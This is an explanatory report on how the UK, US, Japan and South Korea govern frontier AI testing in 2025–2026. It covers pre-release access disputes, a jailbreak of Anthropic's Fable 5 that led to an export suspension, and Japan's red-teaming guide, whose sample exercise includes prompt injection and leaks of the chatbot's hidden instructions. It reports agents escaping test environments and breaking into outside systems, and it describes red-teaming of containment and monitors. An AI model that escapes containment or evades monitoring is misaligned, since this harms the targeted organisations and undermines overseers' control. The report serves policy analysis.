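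On 24 September, Politico reported, citing an unnamed source and a senior American official, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

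The reason makes some sense. A model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers American networks until someone has used it to find and fix their flaws, and every extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. The official's further claim, that this had been American policy for "every new frontier model", is harder to accept, because AISI had tested Astra before its release only weeks earlier. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or officials had applied it unevenly.

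It is also uncertain how far the request explains the loss of Mythos 5.1. Mint says that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, but the company itself said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations. The European Union's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation, but it did not get version 5.1 either, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

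De Zoete acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but stressed that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. This was true, but it was a weaker claim than ministers had made a few months earlier, when they presented AISI as an institute that saw everything important in advance. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

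The government announced on 12 October that AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express points out that the announcement did not specify all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is therefore unclear whether AISI had obtained Mythos 5.1, or how early it would see the next model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Narayan acknowledged the agreement's limits, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

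The episode lasted only a few weeks, but it exposed a weakness that AISI's good relations with companies had concealed. Its agreements assume that developers are free to share their models. In September, another government could stop them with a request, even if they were willing to share.

### The argument over a statutory footing

The governing Labour Party's election manifesto went beyond voluntary agreements, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The article complained that there was still no bill more than a year later. It proposed AISI as the regulator, mainly to enforce a ban on building superintelligence, which is a much bigger step than requiring red teaming. In the Lords in January 2026, a speaker made the narrower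 complaint that the government had "stalled" on its promise, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026).

By then, ministers had twice been asked about powers for AISI, and Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records both answers. Asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. On that view, the medical regulator would oversee a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator a lending system. Asked in October about binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd described AISI's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" into the most serious risks.

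Regulation at the point of use has advantages for a lending system, because the harm depends on how the lender uses it. But it is poorly suited to the risks AISI studies. A person who asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using it in a regulated sector, and no hospital or bank is in a position to test the chatbot's safeguards on everyone's behalf. Only the developer can change those safeguards for all users at once.

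Narayan has made the best case for keeping the system voluntary. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release for the Trends Report, he described AISI's task as working directly with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". The work at Anthropic and OpenAI supports him, since both companies might have been less open with an inspector. His confidence in October that talks had secured access is less persuasive, because they would have to succeed again whenever the US government's attitude changed.

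The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, had already made the opposing case in *Safety first?* (2024). It objected that companies in a voluntary system control the terms on which testers see their models, and that a test result has no consequences unless somebody can act on it. It wanted AISI to work within a wider regulatory structure, with legal powers to get access and to stop unsafe products from reaching the market. It also doubted that laboratory evaluations alone could show that a product is safe in actual use. Legal access would not be enough to resolve that doubt, because a mandatory test can be as narrow as a voluntary one.

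Pressure on the government grew after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, and how confident the government was that developers' tests before deployment were "sufficiently robust" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Under the present system, AISI could answer the last question only for companies that had shown it their tests. Ten days later, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with human rights across all uses of AI, so a law on its model could cover the red teaming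 of frontier models only briefly or not at all.

The government has preferred to work through an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. On 12 October, the government said it would consider strengthening the bill and the rules around it to cover AI systems that escape human control. It would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

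These plans would mostly put duties on the organisations that an AI system might attack. A hospital would have to report that an agent had broken into its records, but the agent's developer would not have to red team it first. Near-miss reporting could come closer to covering developers' testing, depending on who has to report. If it applied to developers and testers, a run in which an agent reached the live internet might count even if it did no damage, and officials would learn about containment failures that they now hear of only when a company or AISI publishes them. The government had not settled these details in October.

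Narayan said in the same announcement that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He advised developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks. If this advice were a rule backed by a penalty, it would be a bar on release, the strictest kind of mandate.

A statutory power would also have solved only part of the problem that arose in September. Parliament could require developers to give AISI access to a model before selling it in Britain, and a reluctant company would then have to accept testing or give up the British market. But if the US government told the company not to share the model, British law could only block its sale in Britain, leaving British users without a product that the company could release elsewhere. Because Britain has no major developer of its own, it would need both a legal right of access, to deal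 with reluctant companies, and an understanding with the United States, so that the US government did not block access.

### The letter of 29 November

In late November, AISI's directors told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that the prospect of systems that improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. Although "highly uncertain", they believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also saw serious weaknesses in today's safety techniques and "no reliable evidence" that these would be good enough for much more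 powerful systems.

AISI's cyber tests help explain the worry. AISI had found that the length of the tasks AI could complete without help was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro. That change raises the growth in a year from just under threefold to more than fivefold. A red team exercise designed around last year's model can therefore test for the wrong threats, and a law that prescribed this year's exercise would soon have the same problem.

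Burnham presented the warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, the day the government published the letter. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement around four "guardrails". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them. Two are that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and that developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents. He asked companies to work with AISI on new standards, offered its expertise to other countries, and said the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November.

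Independent checking of developers would greatly improve on the present arrangement if it covered their red team plans and they could not refuse it. Burnham did not commit to either condition. He can offer the best-funded institute of its kind. The Associated Press estimates, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, that its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. The same report contrasts his call with Donald Trump's dismissal of international guardrails. An agreement without the United States would leave out the government that had just interrupted AISI's access.

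Others in Britain asked for firmer terms. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, because developers were unlikely to open up voluntarily. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said in December that independent evaluators should get access to AI updates before their release. Sunak's government had described the same practice when it launched the institute in 2023. Three years later, pre-release access still depended on the developers' consent and, since September, also on the US government's.

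## United States since 2025: voluntary agreements and a classified test

After January 2025, American developers no longer had to report red team results to the federal government, but several kept sending it unreleased models. By August 2026, the government had also finished a plan for secret tests of models' hacking skills, and the Commerce Department had shown it could take a model off the market worldwide in an evening. Federal officials still set no binding standard for a developer's own red team.

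### CAISI and its agreements

The Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute after the change of president and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. He wanted it to focus on demonstrable threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to study foreign models as well as American ones. Much of the work continued, since the old institute had also tested for biological and cyber risks. The change affected developers less than NIST's failure to finish its guidance on misuse.

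CAISI inherited the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Coverage improved in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the government early access to unreleased models.

CAISI's work has become less transparent. It had published some of its findings, including a September 2025 report that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier than American ones to hijack or to talk into harmful answers. In June 2026, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Outsiders can use published results to check the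 government's methods, and a developer whose own red team found nothing can learn from a weakness that officials found in a rival's model. Secrecy can still be justified when criminals could use a report to learn which model is best at breaking into a bank. Without the reports, the public has to rely mostly on companies to relay CAISI's findings about their models.

The second name change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In official US documents, "super intelligence" or "SI" therefore now means AI in general, not a machine that outperforms every human. There is no sign that the new name brought new powers.

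### The classified benchmark

Trump returned to pre-release testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework around it. The NSA is the American signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

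A developer can ask the government whether a new model, such as one that is unusually good at finding software flaws, counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark and compare the result with a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether the model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

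If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets during this period. The developer and officials choose the trusted partners together. These could include power grid operators, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before criminals could use it to attack them. Because the 30 days end when these partners get the model, the government could have access for much longer than 30 days before the public does.

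The developer can decline at any stage. Trump also specified that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Under this framework, a developer can therefore release a model even if it tests poorly.

The benchmark covers much less than a red team exercise might. It measures whether a model can do advanced cyber work, not how effective its safeguards are. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would not meet the definition. Officials could test safeguards during the 30 days, but Trump did not direct them to.

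Trump also set no standard for a developer's own red teaming. Biden's order required NIST to write a method that developers could follow, while Trump's gives NIST's director only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce, and does not mention CAISI. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their red team results, which would be the closest thing to a design review, though an informal one. NSA officials would be well qualified to ask about cyberattacks, but a company could answer badly without breaking any rule.

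The Congressional Research Service also warns that 30 days may be too short to find a model's risks and that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for spies.

A White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In September, CBS News reported that the administration had not made the framework public. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. The reason for also keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't plan its own red team around it, although officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

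### The objection to the NSA director's role

In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), in which Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects to the way Trump distributed these tasks. Liu argues that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. No outside technical expert is in a position to catch a mistake. If the benchmark overlooked an important kind of attack, the official applying it would be the same one who had approved it. The duty to consult helps only a little, because everyone the director must consult works for the same administration.

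As a remedy, Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres. These are private non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for government agencies under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centres would assess models against the standard, but cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, as none exist at present. Liu notes that the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

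That would make the assessors independent of the developers, but much less independent of the government. Liu wants the Defense Department to designate the centres, and the NSA is part of that department. A laboratory that relies on the department for contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA director that his benchmark is poor. Liu also accepts that another assessor would require money and more time, which is scarce in a 30-day window. Even so, having a second group of experts who did not design the test would be better than not having one.

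### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger tool on Anthropic. The company had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Lutnick ordered Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June to stop any foreign national from using either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's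 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which collected red team results under Biden, administers these controls.

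Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

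Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. The department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export of the model, although a Fable user only sends requests and gets answers, and never receives the model's weights or source code. As Mayer Brown recounts, the Bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the Bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the Bureau lacked that power.

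Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best available reply, that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But under existing export rules, the Bureau doesn't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the code from the program. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. He lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide.

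### A dispute about what counts as a failure

Anthropic disagreed with the government about how serious the jailbreak was. In its 12 June statement, reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), the company said the government had given it no detailed written explanation of the danger. It also said that it had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the British institute AISI and others before release, and that nobody had found a way around all of them.

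Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. The company said it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. By this account, the Amazon researchers had got only slightly past the filters.

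These claims come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale and chose which models to compare. They are still plausible, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks help that a free competing model already gives. The government may have had other concerns that it did not share.

The two sides disagreed about what counted as a failure. If any forbidden answer counted, the Amazon team had succeeded and Fable had failed, but Fable may have passed if only help that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere counted. Officials had not published a criterion before they acted, so Anthropic could not have designed its red team exercises to meet one.

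Anthropic then began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. A technique that let anyone carry out a wide range of attacks by pasting in one paragraph would score high on almost every criterion. A government could write a threshold on such a scale into a rule, but companies with products to sell would need oversight if they drew up the scale.

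To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of a product that its export officials had stopped. A detailed account of CAISI's view of the old safeguards would help in judging whether the suspension was necessary, but the only public account comes from Anthropic.

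### How voluntary the arrangements were

The order of 2 June and the suspension were legally compatible. Trump had said only that section 3 of his order created no licensing power, and he had expressly preserved federal departments' existing legal powers, one of which Lutnick claimed to be using. But developers had heard in the first week of June that they would not need the government's permission to release a model, and by the end of the second week one of them needed a licence to let Canadians use its chatbot.

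On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

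This gives Anthropic's promises more force than the earlier agreements. A company that broke its 2024 agreement with the institute would have lost the benefit of the tests, whereas one that breaks a promise to Lutnick could lose its foreign customers, at least until a court rules on his powers. Anthropic also said it would give designated officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff during tests, and provide computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier work, so not all of it resulted from the suspension.

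OpenAI did not need a letter. On 26 June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in public that he did not think the process was "optimal". OpenAI may have agreed with the security concern or wanted to keep officials' goodwill. But it had just watched the government switch off a competitor's best product, and that must have made the request harder to refuse. (The same applies to the request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic hold new models back from British testers.)

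Section 3 lets a developer decline the classified test, but "voluntary" is a poor description of the companies' position, because the government that offers the test also claims the power to stop a developer's sales and has published no standard for using it. The government suspended Anthropic's models even though the company had cooperated, by its own account for nearly two years, so it would go too far to call the suspension a punishment for refusing to cooperate. The suspension could even discourage cooperation, since a developer might reasonably conclude that months of shared testing would not protect it from the same treatment.

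For red teaming, this may be the worst way to combine voluntary and compulsory measures. A clear standard for release would give a developer a reason to test thoroughly, because a good result would let it sell the model. Here, a good result did not guarantee that the model could stay on the market. Outside researchers found the jailbreak within three days of release, and that was enough to remove the model even though government testers had examined it beforehand. Anthropic argued on 12 June that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. When the controls ended, it asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

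### The White House accord

Officials instead chose another set of promises. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and for unintended hacking, to have an internal team check that this monitoring works, to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

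The outside auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the company decides what it intends. If it plans to have five generalists attack each new model for an afternoon, and they always do, an auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended. A good auditor would also say that the control is too weak, but the signatories did not promise to have anyone assess whether controls are strong enough.

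Business Standard notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. They also acknowledge that turning the four steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

The board committee is the most promising of the four. It is supposed to receive reports from the outside auditor as well as the company's own staff, so bad news about a red team exercise could reach people who are not responsible for the launch date. That will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. The companies choose and pay their evaluators, and can restrict their access or stop using them. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

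### The October practices and the incidents behind them

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October, is CAISSI's clearest statement of what it expects from developers. It contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its main subject is the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and breaks the limits its operator set. An agent that finds its own way onto the internet from a closed test environment would count, but the agencies exclude cases where it does so because an attacker planted an instruction for it to read, since they treat the agent as having followed an order.

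The Hugging Face break-in and the breaches by Anthropic's agents were among many such incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions in training or testing between July and October, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. His own count is above 80, and he says about half of the disclosed cases affected outsiders. The targets included an Australian government health portal and US State Department forms.

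In Anthropic's case, the trouble began when a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An outside reviewer with no special knowledge of AI might have caught this by asking to see the network settings before the test.

The incidents were only part of the reason for the document. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents in May, before the July break-in, and the White House had asked it to work on the subject in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The workshop also covered ordinary malfunctions and attacks on AI systems, so the events of the summer probably explain why agents that escape from tests got their own document first. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response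 Road Map* reports that the wider revision of NIST's incident guidance is still being planned.

Most of the advice is about containment. Developers should give agents access only to what the task requires, let them contact only approved network addresses, and be able to shut them down quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) points out that this advice assumes agents will often find and exploit the operator's errors.

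The agencies therefore want developers to red team the containment. According to The Vanguard USA, they recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before a developer relies on them, and attack the monitoring systems too. Before a laboratory leaves a hundred agents to work on a problem for a week, for example, its testers would try to reach a forbidden network address from inside the environment, or to do something the monitor should notice without triggering it. The testers imitate the model, whereas those attacking a chatbot imitate a malicious customer.

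Using AI systems as testers is itself risky, because a system that is good at escaping might actually escape. The agencies advise using them only where actions outside the scope of the test could not harm critical systems. AI systems took unsanctioned actions in AISI's own tests in July, which shows why this condition is needed.

Developers should also have independent outside auditors and evaluators assess their controls, monitoring and methods for detecting incidents. This goes further than the accord, because auditors can judge whether a method is good, not only whether staff follow it. However, the company's senior leaders decide whether to start or resume a run and should be satisfied with the level of risk, and the agencies gave themselves no part in that decision.

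They also cannot penalise a company that ignores the document. It refers to some existing legal duties, such as reporting certain cybersecurity incidents to CISA, but creates no new ones. It asks developers to report control incidents and near misses voluntarily to CAISI and the NSA. Developers' record of disclosing incidents is mixed so far. The Mitiga executive says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of the breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. He also complains that the practices are written for the laboratories and offer little to the organisations their agents break into. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

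The practices may still influence developers. CAISI drew on its own experience of running secure tests, and members of NIST's consortium, including some who would have to follow the practices, commented on the draft. A customer could write the practices into a contract. If another agent breaks into a hospital, a court could also ask why the developer had ignored them.

### An institute without a director

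Three weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISSI, the institute behind this advice, had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as acting director. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, and OpenAI is among those who have asked policymakers to increase it.

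The Associated Press also reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its AI safety reports no longer appeared. CAISSI can still publish advice, as the October practices show, but it no longer publishes the evidence from its tests, which a developer would need to judge how well the advice works.

Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, but the critics' worry is more serious while the results stay secret, because outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had changed them.

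The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced in early October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none from NIST. No permanent director of CAISSI appears to have been named by early December.

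## Japan and South Korea: a published method and a statutory duty

The Japan AI Safety Institute has given developers the most detailed instructions for running a red team exercise, but nobody has to follow them. The institute describes its role as supporting public and private initiatives. In South Korea, the AI Basic Act has required developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their risks since January 2026, although the relevant article does not mention red teaming.

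### The Japanese guide and its readers

The Japan AI Safety Institute published its guide in September 2024 and revised it on 31 March 2025. The second edition, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), was still the newest in August 2026, according to the guide's web page, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024). For the revision, the institute red teamed a working AI system and used the experience to write a practical annex and sample documents.

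The guide is mostly useful to companies that put a language model into a product. The Japan AI Safety Institute's leaflet promoting it, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイドのご紹介* (2025), addresses firms that build AI into apps, existing systems or business processes. Many of these firms rent the model from another company and can't inspect it, so the institute tells them to test the whole system. A product can be insecure even if its model is well tested, for instance if it runs any command the model writes.

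The method has 15 steps: five for planning, five for the attacks, and five for reporting and repairs. The company should complete a first round before release, then repeat the exercise periodically and when something important changes, such as the model's parameters or its standing instructions.

### Who is on the team

The people who plan and carry out the attacks must be highly skilled at attacking AI systems and independent of the manager responsible for the product. If the company doesn't have enough such people, it can hire an outside firm. The institute suggests a contract that covers confidentiality, bans subcontracting and allows audits. Subject experts join the team to identify harms that a security specialist might miss. For a medical product, the experts could be doctors, pharmacists or lawyers who know health law.

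The product's manager finds the budget, explains how the system works and provides a place to test it. This gives the manager some influence over how thorough the exercise can be. The institute wants the manager involved in decisions about scope and duration without compromising the attackers' independence. It doesn't explain what the attackers should do if the manager gives them too little time.

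### A chatbot over company documents

The Japan AI Safety Institute's sample final report, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド 別添* (2025), applies the whole process to one system. The system is a chatbot that only employees use. When asked a question, it searches the company's documents and passes the relevant ones to a language model, which writes the answer. The documents contain know-how and personal information.

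The sample red team has eight members, including five who plan and carry out the attacks and two subject experts. The team first rates how much each kind of safety matters for this system. It rates security high because a leak would be damaging, and fairness low because the chatbot's answers do not go directly to customers. If the company opened the chatbot to the public, it would have to raise the fairness rating and test for different harms.

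The team then writes risk scenarios describing what could go wrong, where, and with what damage. The attackers suggest weak points, technical staff estimate how feasible an attack is and what it would do to the system, and the risk department considers the effect on the business. The sample team writes seven scenarios. In one, an attacker's instructions override the chatbot's rules. In another, an administrator accidentally uploads a document that ordinary staff shouldn't see.

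The team writes three attack scenarios for each risk scenario, 21 in all. In the first, the team tries to get hostile text past the input checks or into the documents the chatbot reads. In the second, it tries to make the model produce something harmful, and in the third, it tries to get that output past any final filter. The team also uses an automated tool to try about 10,000 ready-made attacks on the model alone, to learn which kinds work. The institute warns that such tools report many false successes, so people have to check the results.

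The team uses all this to write 70 step-by-step procedures. It drops one risk scenario, in which staff read documents they have no right to see. The Japan AI Safety Institute explains in the guide's annex that the test system did not manage access rights, so there was no mismatch to exploit. Dropping the scenario is reasonable for the exercise, but the company would still need to test it in a version that did manage access rights.

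The team runs the remaining 61 procedures, then 12 modified ones and 27 new ones. Seven of the 100 succeed or may have succeeded: four original procedures, one modified procedure and two new ones. A team that had stuck to its original plan would have missed three of the seven. It would also have missed one of the three underlying weaknesses, the possible leak of the chatbot's hidden instructions, because only a new procedure exposed it. A regulator that required testers to keep to a list of attacks approved in advance would make exercises worse.

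(The institute planted a confidential document and a poisoned one in the system so that some attacks could succeed. The sample therefore shows how to run and report an exercise, and is no guide to how secure such chatbots usually are.)

### What the team records and who reads it

During the attacks, the team keeps logs and takes screenshots of successes. It then reports the dates, conditions, attack routes and scenarios. For each success, it explains what the attackers wanted, what they typed, how the system responded and why they counted the result as a success. It also reports whether the system's operators noticed. The company can use these records to repeat an attack after a fix and check whether the fix works.

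An outside reviewer could learn a lot from such a report, but the institute's list of contents omits the testers' expertise and the hours they spent, both of which developers were to record under the American draft guidance. The sample report includes the roles and a schedule, so a company would disclose more by copying the sample than by following the list.

The attackers first send their report to the product's manager and other departments, such as information security, who check it for factual errors. The manager then writes the final report, adding the likely effect on the business and possible repairs. Senior executives receive this report "if necessary", but they have to approve the plan for repairs. If the attackers find something urgent, they tell the people concerned immediately.

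The person in charge of the product therefore decides how to describe its risks to the executives. In the sample, one attack gets the chatbot to produce harmful text, and the final report describes the practical risk as small because employees review the text before any customer sees it. That may well be true, but a manager with a deadline would have a reason to believe it, and the institute does not ask for the attackers' view of the final report. Sending executives both reports would take little effort.

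Companies don't have to show either report to anyone outside. The institute doesn't ask for copies, and it advises companies to guard the reports closely because attackers could use them. Secrecy is sensible for details of an unrepaired weakness, but without copies the institute can't tell whether companies apply its method well. This gap is common. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and compliance.

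### What the guide leaves open

The institute sets no minimum amount of red teaming. It asks companies to make the scope and duration adequate while taking into account their budget and release date, and a company could use either to excuse a short exercise. The sample report explicitly does not claim that its scenarios and procedures were numerous, broad or detailed enough.

The company also decides whether to count an attack as a success when there are signs that it might work, or only when there is proof that it does. The sample team chose the looser standard, and might have reported fewer than seven successes from the same 100 procedures if it had required proof.

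Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the institute recommends repeating attacks. It tells companies to choose the number of repetitions but doesn't suggest a figure. If an attack works once in 20 attempts on average, a team needs 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Two companies could follow the guide and reach opposite conclusions about this attack because one tried it only once.

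The guide's largest gap is in its coverage of the dangers of frontier models. It has no method for testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It mainly discusses using AI agents as attackers, not testing whether an agent will escape its test environment.

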